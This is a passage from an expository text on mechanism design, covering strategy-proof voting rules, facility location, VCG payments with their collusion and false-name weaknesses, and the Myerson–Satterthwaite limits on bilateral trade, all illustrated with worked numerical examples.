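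A designer may also know something about how strong the preferences are. Suppose five parties use a rule that picks an option if at least four of them rank it first, and otherwise draws a random dictator. Three parties rank B first and one ranks C first. The fifth values A at 10, C at 0 and B somewhere in between. If the fifth party is honest, A wins 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. If it claims to like B best, B always wins. It therefore gains by lying only if it values B at more than 5.

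*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) proves in general that a party can't gain by lying under this rule if it prefers its first choice to its second by at least as much as it prefers its second to its last. A version that picks an option outright whenever all but k parties rank it first keeps a party truthful if the first of these gaps is at least k times the second. Another rule in the paper picks any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise draws with equal chances from all the options that someone ranks first. With three options, this rule keeps a party truthful if the first gap is at least as large as the second. The paper also shows that if some parties are nearly indifferent between their two favorites, no efficient rule that keeps them truthful can be much more decisive than random dictatorship.

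### Accepting an approximately efficient outcome

If no such restriction gives a good enough rule, the designer can keep strategy-proofness and accept a somewhat worse outcome. In *Approximate mechanism design without money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) asked how much worse the outcome has to be. In their basic problem, a public facility must be placed on a line, and each party's loss is its distance from the facility.

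If the aim is to minimize the total distance, the median is optimal as well as strategy-proof. If the aim is to minimize the largest distance, the best location is halfway between the two outermost ideal points. With ideal points of 10, 40 and 90, that is 50, and nobody is more than 40 away. But the third party can again pull the midpoint toward 90 by reporting a point far beyond it.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use randomness can't guarantee a largest distance of less than twice the optimum. To see why, suppose such a rule does better, and put two parties at 0 and 1. The smallest possible largest distance is ½, so the rule must keep it below 1, which means placing the facility at some point y strictly between them. Now suppose the second party is really at y. If it reports this honestly, the rule must place the facility strictly between 0 and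 y. If it claims to be at 1 instead, it gets the facility at exactly y, so it gains by lying and the rule isn't strategy-proof.

A lottery can lower the factor of 2 to 1.5. The Left-Right-Middle rule picks the lowest reported point a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time, and the midpoint between them half the time. If the party at 90 reports 100 instead, the highest point moves 10 away from it, which adds 2.5 to its average distance from the chosen point. The midpoint moves 5 closer, which subtracts 2.5, so the average distance stays the same. According to *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013), no strategy-proof lottery has a better guarantee.

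| Rule | Outcome | Total distance | Largest distance | Strategy-proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 40 | 80 | 50 | yes |
| Mean | 46.7 | 86.7 | 43.3 | no |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 50 | 90 | 40 | no |
| Lowest point | 10 | 110 | 80 | yes |
| Left-Right-Middle | 10, 50 or 90 | 105 on average | 60 on average | yes |

The median does better here than the lottery on both measures. The lottery has the better worst-case guarantee. For example, when two of three parties share the same ideal point, the median leaves the third at twice the optimal distance. But the lottery requires a stronger assumption. The median is truthful for any single-peaked preferences, while the lottery balances the gains and losses from misreporting only if costs rise in proportion to distance. A party that minds the first few steps away from its ideal point less than later ones would exaggerate.

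Random dictatorship offers a guarantee of this kind for problems with no structure. If each of n parties is equally likely to be picked as dictator, each gets its favorite outcome with probability at least 1/n, whatever the others report. With two parties, each therefore gets, on average, at least half the value of its best outcome, but with twenty parties the guarantee is only a twentieth.

### Relying on lies being hard to find

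In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested another defense, which is to make profitable lies hard to find even when they exist. They described a voting rule under which the winner is easy to compute but finding a successful lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes.

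Many other rules lack this protection. Bartholdi and his colleagues gave a simple method that finds a successful lie under Borda scoring whenever one exists. In the opening example, the other two parties' ballots give A 6 points, B 4, C 2 and D none. The third party puts B first, which brings B's total to 7. It then fills each lower place with an option whose total would stay below 7. C can go second and D third, which leaves A last with 6 points. The resulting ballot, B, C, D, A, is the same lie that worked in the opening example.

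NP-hardness also concerns only the hardest cases, and only when there are many options. With four options there are 24 possible ballots, and a party that knows the other votes can try them all. With ten options there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check easily.

Later results showed that manipulation is often easy in typical cases too. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed in 2008 that with three options, even random lies succeed fairly often under rules that treat the options alike and aren't close to dictatorial. In 2012, Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended this to any larger number of options and dropped the requirement of equal treatment. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a random lie helps the liar shrinks only polynomially as parties and options are added, so a computer can find useful lies by trial and error. Real preferences aren't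 random, so this doesn't prove that any particular election is easy to manipulate. But a designer shouldn't assume that a ruthless agent with a computer will fail to find a useful lie.

Lack of information is often a bigger obstacle to lying. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues note in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (2026) that under many rules a voter can't be sure a lie is safe without knowing a large share of the other votes. If the other two parties in the opening example had ranked the options A, C, B, D and C, A, B, D, the third party's lie would have made C win instead of A, which that party prefers. Secret, simultaneous ballots therefore give some protection, though less if the parties know each other well.

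Berker and colleagues also propose comparing rules by how much a lie can achieve. They count how many extra copies of its honest ballot a party would need, in the worst case, to do as well as it could with its best lie. In the opening example the number is two. One extra ballot of B, A, C, D only ties A and B, while two make B win by 13 points to 12. Under Borda scoring with m options, the number is m − 2, however many people vote. Under plurality voting, where each party names one favorite, it is about half the number of voters. Under instant runoff, which is known for making successful lies hard to find, it is n − 1 with n voters, so a lie that does succeed can have a very large effect.

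They proved that if a rule treats all voters alike and lets every option win, then no limit below m − 2 can hold for every number of voters. Borda scoring is therefore the best choice by this measure when many people vote on a few options, but it may not be in a small group. With three voters and four options, a lie can be worth two extra ballots under Borda scoring but only one under plurality.

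## Charging each party for its effect on the others

If the parties can pay, a rule can charge each one for the loss its presence causes the others. Even a ruthless agent then does best by reporting its true values.

William Vickrey worked this out for auctions in 1961. Economists largely ignored the discovery for a decade, according to Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 applied the same idea to public projects such as bridges, and economists now call the general procedure the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. It has three steps:

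1. Each party reports what every option is worth to it in money.
2. The mechanism picks the option with the largest total reported value.
3. For each party, the mechanism works out which option would have won without that party. The party pays the difference between what that option and the chosen one are worth to the others, according to their reports.

Suppose Jack, Jill and Tom must choose between options A and B. A is worth $30 more than B to Jack, $20 more to Jill and $40 less to Tom. If all three are honest, A wins by $10. Without Jack, B would win, because Tom would lose more from A than Jill would gain. Jack's presence therefore costs the other two a combined $20, which he pays. Without Jill, B would win by $10, so she pays $10. Tom pays nothing, because A would win without him too.

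Tom could stop A by claiming that it would cost him $60. But that would deprive Jack and Jill of an option worth $50 to them, so he would have to pay $50 to avoid a loss of $40, leaving him $10 worse off than if he had told the truth.

| Reports (Jack, Jill, Tom) | Winner | Jack pays | Jill pays | Tom pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +30, +20, −40 (all honest) | A | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| +30, +20, −60 (Tom lies) | B | $0 | $0 | $50 |
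| +100, +20, −40 (Jack lies) | A | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| +100, +100, −40 (Jack and Jill lie) | A | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the parties bid for a single item, VCG gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100, $80 and $50, the winner pays $80 because the item would otherwise have gone to someone who values it at $80.

### Why the truth is best

Write v_j(o) for the value party j reports for option o, and o* for the option the mechanism picks. After paying, party i is left with

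u_i(θ_i, o*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o*) − max_o Σ_{j≠i} v_j(o).

The mechanism calculates the last term without using party i's report, so party i can't change it. All party i can do is try to make the first two terms as large as possible, which means getting the option with the largest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the option with the largest sum of reported values. If party i reports truthfully, these are the same sum, and the mechanism picks exactly the option that party i would have picked for itself. This holds whatever the others report and whatever party i believes about them, so VCG is strategy-proof. (Whether people who face such a rule notice this is a question for experiments.)

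The proof still works if we replace the last term with any other amount that party i's report can't affect. Economists call the resulting rules Groves mechanisms. Both versions of the painting rule for Jack and Jill's house, with and without the fixed charge of $150, are Groves mechanisms. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if the parties may hold any values, every rule that is both efficient and strategy-proof is a Groves mechanism. A designer who wants both properties can therefore adjust only the amounts that replace the last term.

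VCG does not guarantee that every party will want to take part. Tom loses $40 although he pays nothing. He has no reason to stay away if A would go ahead without him, but he will walk away if that blocks A. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* gives two conditions, both met by an ordinary auction, under which nobody loses by taking part in VCG: a party's presence never rules out an option, and no party is harmed by the option that the others would choose without it.

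VCG also never runs a deficit if removing any one party would leave the others no worse off. This guarantee fails when a party contributes something, such as labor or an item for sale, because the mechanism must then pay that party. With one buyer and one seller, it pays out more than it takes in.

### What the payments presuppose

The proof subtracts a payment from a value, so both must be in the same unit. It therefore assumes that money is worth the same to a party whatever the decision and however much the party has already paid.

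The decision also depends on how much a dollar matters to each party. If Jack and Jill are rich and Tom is poor, their $50 may represent a minor convenience and his $40 a week's food. VCG still picks A, which is efficient in the sense used here, but a designer who cares about welfare may not want that outcome.

A party may also be unable to pay. Suppose Jack has only $15. If he reports his true value, he owes $20. If he reports only the $15 he can afford, B wins by $5 and the group misses the better option. Unpaid bills are an obvious sign of this problem. A less obvious sign is that parties' reports don't exceed the money they have. Deposits prevent default, but they don't stop parties from underreporting because they lack money.

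Points can't replace money if parties can't spend them on anything else. Unless a ruthless agent needs its points for later decisions, it loses nothing by giving them up, so it claims as much as the rules allow.

### When parties coordinate their reports

If Jack alone raises his claim from $30 to $100, his own bill stays at $20, but Jill's falls to zero because A would now win without her. Jill can do the same for Jack, so if both claim $100, neither pays anything.

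Neither Jack nor Jill has a reason to break such an agreement, since each already gets A for free. Tom can't profitably stop A, because he would have to claim a loss of more than $200 and then pay $200. The trick works even if A is a bad choice. If A were worth only $5 each to Jack and Jill, they could still impose a $40 loss on Tom for a combined gain of $10.

Jack and Jill risk having to pay only if they underestimate the opposition. If Tom stood to lose $150, they would each owe $50, but they can avoid this by claiming millions. A cap on claims doesn't help much, because any cap that lets Tom report his true loss of $40 also lets Jack and Jill claim $40 each, which is enough to get A without paying.

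In a single-item auction where the bidders' values are $100, $80 and $50, the top two can agree that the $80 bidder will stay silent, which lowers the price from $80 to $50. The silent bidder can't gain by breaking the agreement, because to win it would have to pay $100 for an item it values at $80. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls such agreements probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue, and notes that the many court cases involve only the bidders who were caught.

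A designer can't prove collusion from the reports alone, because claims of $100, $100 and −$40 would lead to the same payments if they were true. But the designer can compare what a group of parties paid with what it would have paid as a single party. Jack and Jill would pay $40 as a single party, because together they cost Tom that much. Separately, they pay a total of $30 if they are honest and nothing if they collude. A large gap shows where collusion would have been profitable, and the designer can then look for outside evidence of those parties' true values.

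The problem remains even with many participants. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) cites Hellwig's earlier result that, for choices along a scale with single-peaked preferences, a rule is strategy-proof against groups only if it amounts to a series of votes between neighboring options. A plain vote between A and B would give Jack and Jill no reason to exaggerate, but it would ignore how much Tom loses.

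### One party under several names

A party can manipulate the result without an accomplice by registering under two names. If Jill has no stake in the decision, B beats A by $10. But if Jack also registers as a fourth party and claims $100 for A under each name, A wins and he pays nothing.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied auctions in which people bid for combinations of goods. In their example, one bidder values each of two items at $7 and the pair at $14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at $12. Under its own name, the first bidder wins both items and pays $12. If it bids under two names, each offering $7 for one item, each name pays the rival's $12 minus the other name's $7, or $5, so the bidder gets the pair for $10.

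They also proved that no efficient auction of this kind can make it best for every bidder to report its true values under a single name. Suppose one could, and two separate bidders each valued one item at $7, while the rival valued the pair at $12. Either bidder would still win by claiming just over $5. The auction can't charge a bidder more than it claims, or a bidder who really had that value would lose by taking part. So it can't charge an honest $7 bidder more than about $5, or that bidder would lower its claim.

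A single bidder who values each item at $7 could pose as these two people, so the auction can't charge it more than about $10 for the pair. Now suppose a bidder values each item at $5.50. If it is honest, the rival should win, since the rival values the pair at $12 and the bidder values it at only $11. If the bidder claims $7 per item, it gets the pair for about $10, which is less than the pair is worth to it, so it lies.

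VCG is safe from false names if a new bidder always adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The example violates the condition because a bidder who wants one item at $7 adds nothing when only the rival is present, but $2 when another such bidder is there too.

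False names are hard to spot afterwards, because a new identity on the internet takes little more than a new email address. The practical defense is to verify identities before anyone reports their values. Where that is impossible, a designer can give up some efficiency to remove the incentive to use false names. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that does this, though it sometimes allocates the goods inefficiently. In simulations, the auction did better than always selling everything as one bundle.

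### What happens to the money

When all three parties report honestly in the example, VCG collects $30 to choose an option worth only $10 more to the group than B. If the money leaves the group, the three are $20 worse off in total than if they had picked B without asking anyone.

Refunding the money equally, $10 each, would let Tom and Jack gain by lying. If Tom claimed a loss of $49, A would still win by $1, but Jack's bill would rise to $29 and Jill's to $19, raising Tom's refund from $10 to $16. If Jack instead lowered his claim to $21, Jill's bill would rise to $19 and his own refund to $13.

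No other way of dividing the money solves this in general. *Mechanism Design* credits Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with the proof that no rule can be efficient, be strategy-proof and always balance its budget. For two parties, the result follows from their theorem about Groves mechanisms. Under any such mechanism, each party receives the other's reported value for the chosen option, minus an amount that its own report can't affect. If the payments always sum to zero, the total reported value of the chosen option must therefore be the sum of two numbers, one that depends only on Jack's report and one that depends only on Jill's.

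Now suppose each of them reports either +$10 or −$10 for A, and B is worth zero. If the total splits in this way, the total when both report +$10 plus the total when both report −$10 must equal the sum of the totals in the two mixed cases, because both sums add the same four numbers. But the total is $20 when both report +$10 and zero in the other three cases, so the two sums differ and the total cannot split this way.

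There are exceptions. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet) mentions one for utility functions of a particular quadratic form. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* (d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet) identifies another for cases where each party has only two possible values.

The group could also give the money to someone who has no stake in the decision, but that person would then have a reason to cheat. The recipient could raise the total collected from $30 to $48 by inventing a fourth party who claims to lose $9 from A. Auctioneers are similarly tempted to enter a fake bid just below the highest one. The parties can check for such fakes if the organizer publishes all the reports with verified names.

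A mechanism can sometimes refund part of the money it collects without giving anyone a reason to lie. In 2006 Cavallo proposed returning only money that the mechanism would collect whatever the recipient reported. In a single-item auction with n bidders, each gets 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. With bids of $100, $80 and $50, the two highest bidders get $16.67 each and the lowest gets $26.67, so the mechanism returns $60 of the $80 it collects. In the choice between A and B, this method refunds nothing, because each of the three could have made a report that left nobody paying anything.

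The budget surplus is mainly a problem for small groups, because it usually disappears in large ones. A party pays more than its normal share of the cost only if it is pivotal, meaning that its presence changes the decision, and this becomes rare as the group grows. Hellwig proved that the chance of any surplus tends to zero if the cost of the project grows in proportion to the number of parties.

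### Charging for expected effects

In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed how to balance the budget exactly by accepting the weaker standard of truthfulness. (Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year.) The mechanism again picks the option with the largest total reported value. It then credits each party with the value the others can expect from the decision given that party's report, calculated from the known probabilities of the others' values instead of their actual reports. The other parties pay for each credit in equal shares, so all payments sum to zero.

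If the others are honest, a party's own value plus its credit on average equals the total value of the decision. An honest report makes that total as large as possible. The party's share of the others' credits doesn't depend on its own report, so it can't gain by lying.

In Jack and Jill's $300 painting problem, suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. They paint if their reports add up to at least $300, and split the bill equally. Let x be the amount by which Jack's report exceeds $150. His credit is 37.5 − x²/600 dollars, and Jill's has the same form. The $37.50 terms cancel, so Jack in effect pays Jill x²/600 dollars, and she pays him the corresponding amount for her report. Reports far from $150 in either direction therefore cost more than reports near it.

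If painting the room is worth $120 to Jack and $290 to Jill, they paint it. Jill pays Jack $32.67 and he pays her $1.50. Compared with leaving the room unpainted, Jack gains $1.17 and Jill gains about $109. Under VCG with the same equal split of the bill, Jill would pay an extra $30 that neither of them could keep, and Jack would lose $30.

This mechanism is truthful only in equilibrium. For example, if Jack values the room at $200 and learns that Jill values it at more than $150, he can claim $150, which still gets the room painted and saves him $4.17.

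The mechanism also depends on what the parties believe about each other, as Myerson's rule for the two traders does. The simplest version assumes that a party's own value tells it nothing about the others' values, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet acknowledged is very restrictive. They found a weaker condition that also suffices when each party has finitely many possible values. With Crémer, they later showed that when two parties have more than three possible values each, no efficient, balanced mechanism is truthful in equilibrium for some beliefs.

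A designer can't avoid the problem by using one mechanism for all beliefs. Hellwig proved that, with more than two parties, no efficient rule that balances the budget and treats the parties alike stays truthful in equilibrium under every probability distribution of values. This holds even if the designer knows that the values are independent draws from the same distribution.

The parties may also be unwilling to take part. If Jill doesn't care about the walls, the room stays unpainted, but she pays Jack $37.50 and receives only $12.50 on average. Anyone who values the painted room at less than about $122 expects to lose by taking part. Before they know their own values, though, Jack and Jill each expect to gain $25. Hellwig found the same pattern more generally, so a designer using this mechanism should get the parties to commit to it before they learn their values.

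## Trading between two parties who can each refuse

VCG can run a deficit, and charging for expected effects can make people regret taking part. A buyer and a seller usually can't accept either drawback. By the time they meet, each knows what the object is worth to them, each can walk away, and nobody else will add money to the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule leads them to make every worthwhile trade under these conditions.

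Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single object. The seller's cost is what the object is worth to the seller if there is no sale. The conditions are:

- Each trader knows only their own number, and it gives no clue to the other's.
- The buyer's value can be anything in one known range and the seller's cost anything in another, and the ranges overlap.
- Both traders care only about their average gain in money.
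- Participation is voluntary for each trader, whatever their own number is.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

No mechanism that is truthful in equilibrium can then guarantee a trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any haggling procedure can either.

### Why honesty costs more than the trade is worth

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and the average gain in those cases is 1/3. A rule under which every worthwhile trade happened would therefore create an average gain of 1/6 per meeting.

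Under such a rule, a buyer with value v trades whenever the seller's cost is below v, which happens with probability v. This buyer could instead pretend to have a slightly lower value. It would then get the object almost as often, on the same terms as a buyer who really had the lower value, but would enjoy it slightly more each time. To prevent this, the rule must let the buyer's expected gain rise with v, at a rate equal to the probability of trade. A buyer with value 0 can't expect less than zero, so a buyer with value v must expect at least

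∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

The two information rents thus add up to 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6. VCG has exactly this deficit. It charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value, so each trader receives the whole gain v − c, although the trade creates that gain only once. No other payments can avoid the deficit, because the rents follow from how often each buyer and seller trades.

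For other ranges, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ (1 − F(t)) G(t) dt,

where 1 − F(t) is the probability that the buyer's value exceeds t, G(t) is the probability that the seller's cost is below t, and t runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. This is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

A small overlap does little harm, though. If the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer's value anywhere from 0.9 to 1.9, a fixed price of 0.95 captures about 95% of the possible gains.

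The other conditions matter too. Suppose the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, list further exceptions from earlier work. Trade approaches efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers, and two traders can sometimes trade efficiently if their values are correlated.

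Garratt and Pycia also show that the theorem depends on money being worth the same to a trader with or without the object. In their main example, owning the object makes money more enjoyable, so both traders can accept a lottery in which the winner gets the object and all of both traders' money. Each trader's chance of winning equals their share of the total money. The lottery is efficient and voluntary, and neither trader has to report a value. Few people would stake all their money on one sale, but the example shows that the theorem fits small purchases better than large ones.

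### The best rule without a subsidy

In the example with values from 0 to 1, we can work out which trades a rule should give up. If a buyer with value v trades more often, the fraction 1 − v of buyers with higher values must get larger rents, because they could pretend to have value v. Similarly, if a seller with cost c trades more often, the fraction c of sellers with lower costs must get larger rents. A trade between these two therefore creates a gain of v − c but requires rents of (1 − v) + c, which is 1 minus the gain.

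Since total rents can't exceed total gains, the average gain per completed trade must be at least 1/2. If the traders made every worthwhile trade, the average would be only 1/3. The trades with the smallest gains also require the largest rents, so the rule should drop those first. If the traders trade only when v exceeds c by at least d, the average gain per trade is d + (1 − d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d = 1/4.

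The best rule therefore allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The traders then deal in 9/32 of meetings, or about 28%, and the average gain per meeting is 9/64, which is 84% of the maximum of 1/6.

Hiring a broker who keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives reduces the gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the broker's most profitable rule allows a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The average gain falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

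### How traders shade their bids in a sealed-bid auction

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure, the double auction, that reaches the 9/64 limit in this example. It is the halfway rule that Erika and Peter used for the piano, with the buyer naming a bid and the seller an ask at the same time.

To find an equilibrium, suppose the buyer expects the seller's ask to be spread evenly upward from some lowest ask L. Raising the bid b slightly has two effects. It wins a few more trades, each worth v − b to the buyer, and it raises the price by half the increase in all the trades the buyer would have won anyway. The number of those trades is proportional to b − L. The best bid balances the two effects:

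v − b = (b − L)/2, so b = (2v + L)/3.

If H is the highest bid the seller expects, the seller's best ask is likewise a = (2c + H)/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with cost 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Together these give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, so the traders' strategies are

b = 2v/3 + 1/12 and a = 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer whose value is above 1/4 therefore understates it by a third of the distance from 1/4, and a seller whose cost is below 3/4 overstates it by a third of the distance to 3/4. Buyers below 1/4 and sellers above 3/4 never trade, so their offers don't matter. For example, a buyer with value 1 bids 0.75, and a seller with cost 0 asks 0.25. A buyer with value 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with cost 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. In general, the bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when v ≥ c + 1/4, which is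 the condition for trade under the best rule.

So traders can reach the limit without telling the truth, as Kilgour, Brams and Kaplan (2011) also note in *Three procedures for inducing honesty in bargaining*. But they may not reach it, because the double auction has many other equilibria. In one, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1, and they never trade. In another, everyone who would not lose by trading at 1/2 names that price, and everyone else makes an offer that rules out a deal. Letting the traders talk before they bid can add more equilibria.

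The double auction also succeeds here because values are evenly spread. Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1989 that for almost all other distributions of values, the auction's equilibria fall short of the best rule, according to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015).

### Why strategy-proof trade requires a posted price

The obvious strategy-proof rule for a buyer and a seller is a posted price, like the $90 in Myerson's example. At a price of 1/2, they trade when v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain is 1/8, only a ninth less than the best rule's 9/64.

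The price doesn't have to be exactly right. A price p gives an average gain of p(1 − p)/2. A price of 0.3 therefore yields 0.105, which is 84% of what the best price yields. But the designer needs a rough idea of where the values lie, since a price of 5 would produce no trades.

No strategy-proof rule does better than a posted price if the seller must receive what the buyer pays and neither may lose from a trade. Under a rule that doesn't use chance, a buyer that could get the object at a lower price by changing its report would do so. So for the rule to be strategy-proof, the price of a trade can't depend on the buyer's report, and for the same reason it can't depend on the seller's.

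If any two pairs of reports each lead to a trade, the higher of the two reported values and the lower of the two reported costs must also lead to a trade, because a more eager trader can't be less likely to trade under a strategy-proof rule. We can get from either original pair to this one by changing one report at a time without changing the price, so all trades take place at the same price. Anyone who would gain from trading at that price can claim to be as eager as the traders who do trade, so the rule can't exclude them.

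A rule can draw the posted price by lottery. In 1987 Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved, under some technical conditions, that no other kind of rule is possible. Čopič and Ponsatí removed those conditions in *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (2016). They proved that if a rule for two such traders is strategy-proof, uses no subsidy and lets either trader refuse any deal, it gives each trader the same average payoff as a price drawn by lottery. The lottery wastes gains only if it sometimes draws a price at which no buyer or no seller would ever trade.

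### Traders who think only a few steps ahead

Another advantage of posted prices is that traders don't need to predict each other's behavior. Crawford studied traders who predict such behavior only crudely. A one-step trader assumes the other's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and chooses the best response. A two-step trader assumes the other is a one-step trader.

In the double auction, a one-step buyer thinks the lowest ask is 0, so the formula above gives a bid of 2v/3. A one-step seller asks 2c/3 + 1/3. Both shade more than they would in equilibrium, and they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which cuts the average gain to 1/12. Two-step traders expect these tough offers, so they shade less than they would in equilibrium. Apart from traders near the ends of the range, they trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/6. The limit of 9/64 applies to ruthless traders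 in equilibrium. Honest traders can beat it, and so can mistaken traders, as some people have in experiments.

A designer can help one-step traders by asking for their values directly. The designer would have them trade if the reported v is at least the reported c + 1/4, at a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6. The double auction produces the same trades and prices in equilibrium. But now a one-step trader's assumption about the other's report is correct if the other is honest, because true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Honest reports are then best for both one-step and two-step traders, and the average gain returns to 9/64. The revelation principle treats the two procedures as equivalent, but they can lead to different results for these traders.

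If values are not spread evenly, a one-step trader has false beliefs about an honest partner, while a two-step trader who expects honesty has correct beliefs. A designer who can't tell how many steps each trader thinks ahead therefore needs a rule that makes honesty the best policy under both sets of beliefs. Crawford proved that only posted prices do this, apart from special cases such as evenly spread values.

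### Paying a bonus or giving up deals

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour proposed changes to the double auction that remove both traders' reason to shade. Under their bonus procedure, whenever the traders make a deal, an outsider adds a bonus equal to the difference between the bid and the ask, and the traders split it. In effect, the buyer pays the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's bid. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* notes that honest bidding is then the only strategy that is best whatever the other trader does.

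The traders make every worthwhile trade, and the bonus costs the outsider 1/6 on average, the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula allows. But the bonus also gives the traders a reason to collude. Suppose the object is worth 0.8 to the seller and 0.2 to the buyer. If they agree on a bid of 1 and an ask of 0, they trade at 1/2 and split a bonus of 1. Because the outsider pays the bonus, each gains 0.2 even though the trade destroys 0.6 of value.

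The traders could fund the bonus by each paying a fee of 1/12 in advance. But a buyer with a value below about 0.41 would expect to lose, and so would a seller with a cost above about 0.59. The fee works if the traders agree to it before they know their own value or cost, because each can then expect to gain 1/12 after paying it.

Sometimes an outsider has a good reason to subsidize a negotiation. Brams and Mitts (2014), in *Law and Mechanism Design*, want courts to use procedures that induce honesty, including the bonus procedure, in pretrial settlement talks. When such talks fail, the public pays for more litigation, so a subsidy might save the public at least as much as it costs.

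Brams and Kilgour's penalty procedure needs no subsidy. In the example, the traders deal at the halfway price with a probability equal to the bid minus the ask. If the bid is 0.7 and the ask is 0.4, they trade at 0.55 with a probability of 30%. A buyer who bids below their true value gets a better price but loses more from the lower chance of a deal. Čopič and Ponsatí point out that the procedure gives each trader the same average payoff as a posted price drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average gain is 1/12, which is less than under a fixed price of 1/2.

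| Procedure | How often they trade | Average gain from trade | Strategy-proof? | Outside subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus procedure | 50% | 1/6 (0.167) | yes | 1/6 |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | 28% | 9/64 (0.141) | no | none |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 (0.125) | yes | none |
| Penalty procedure | 17% | 1/12 (0.083) | yes | none |

The penalty procedure is also hard to enforce. When a buyer bids 0.7 and a seller asks 0.4, they must walk away 70% of the time from a deal that both now know is worth making. If they expect to reopen the talks afterwards, they have a reason to shade their offers again.

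A third procedure uses an independent appraisal as the price, and the parties trade if that price lies between the ask and the bid. This is a posted price that the designer doesn't have to choose. It gives the parties reason to report their values truthfully only if they can't influence the appraiser.

Brams, Kaplan and Kilgour's *A Simple Bargaining Mechanism That Elicits Truthful Reservation Prices* proposes that the traders first report their reservation prices to a referee, who announces only whether a deal is possible. If it is, each trader makes an offer. If both offers fall between the two reservation prices, they trade at the average. If only one does, that offer becomes the price, but the deal goes through only half the time. This makes the reports to the referee truthful, but the mechanism can't beat the 9/64 limit, because the traders can still refuse and nobody subsidizes them.

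### Sharing ownership in advance

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient trade can become possible if both parties own part of the object from the start. Suppose Jack and Jill each own half of a boat, and the whole boat is worth something between 0 and 1 to each of them, with all values equally likely. Giving the boat to whoever values it more creates an average gain of 1/6, the same as in the example with one owner.

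The rents are much smaller, though. Jack would like to understate his value if it is high, because he will probably buy Jill's half, and to overstate it if it is low, because he will probably sell his own. At a value of 1/2 he is equally likely to buy or sell, so the two temptations cancel. The rule must give him (v − 1/2)²/2 more at a value of v than at 1/2. This extra amount averages only 1/24. The two owners' rents total 1/12, which leaves half of the gain for them to share.

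The same calculation shows that efficient trade is possible here if neither party owns more than about 79% of the boat. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) attributes the difference to who is hardest to persuade to take part. With a single owner, it is the seller with the highest cost or the buyer with the lowest value. With shared ownership, it is someone whose value is in the middle of the range, who needs less persuading.

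Co-owners can use Fair Buy-Sell, a simple procedure that Brams and Mitts describe. Both name a price for the boat, and whoever names the higher one buys the other's half at the average of the two prices. Brams and Mitts report that equal owners have an incentive to name their true price. The true price is the only offer that can never lead to a loss, but owners can do better on average by moving toward the middle. In equilibrium, an owner who values the boat at v names 2v/3 + 1/6. Since a higher value leads to a higher offer, the boat still always goes to whoever values it more.

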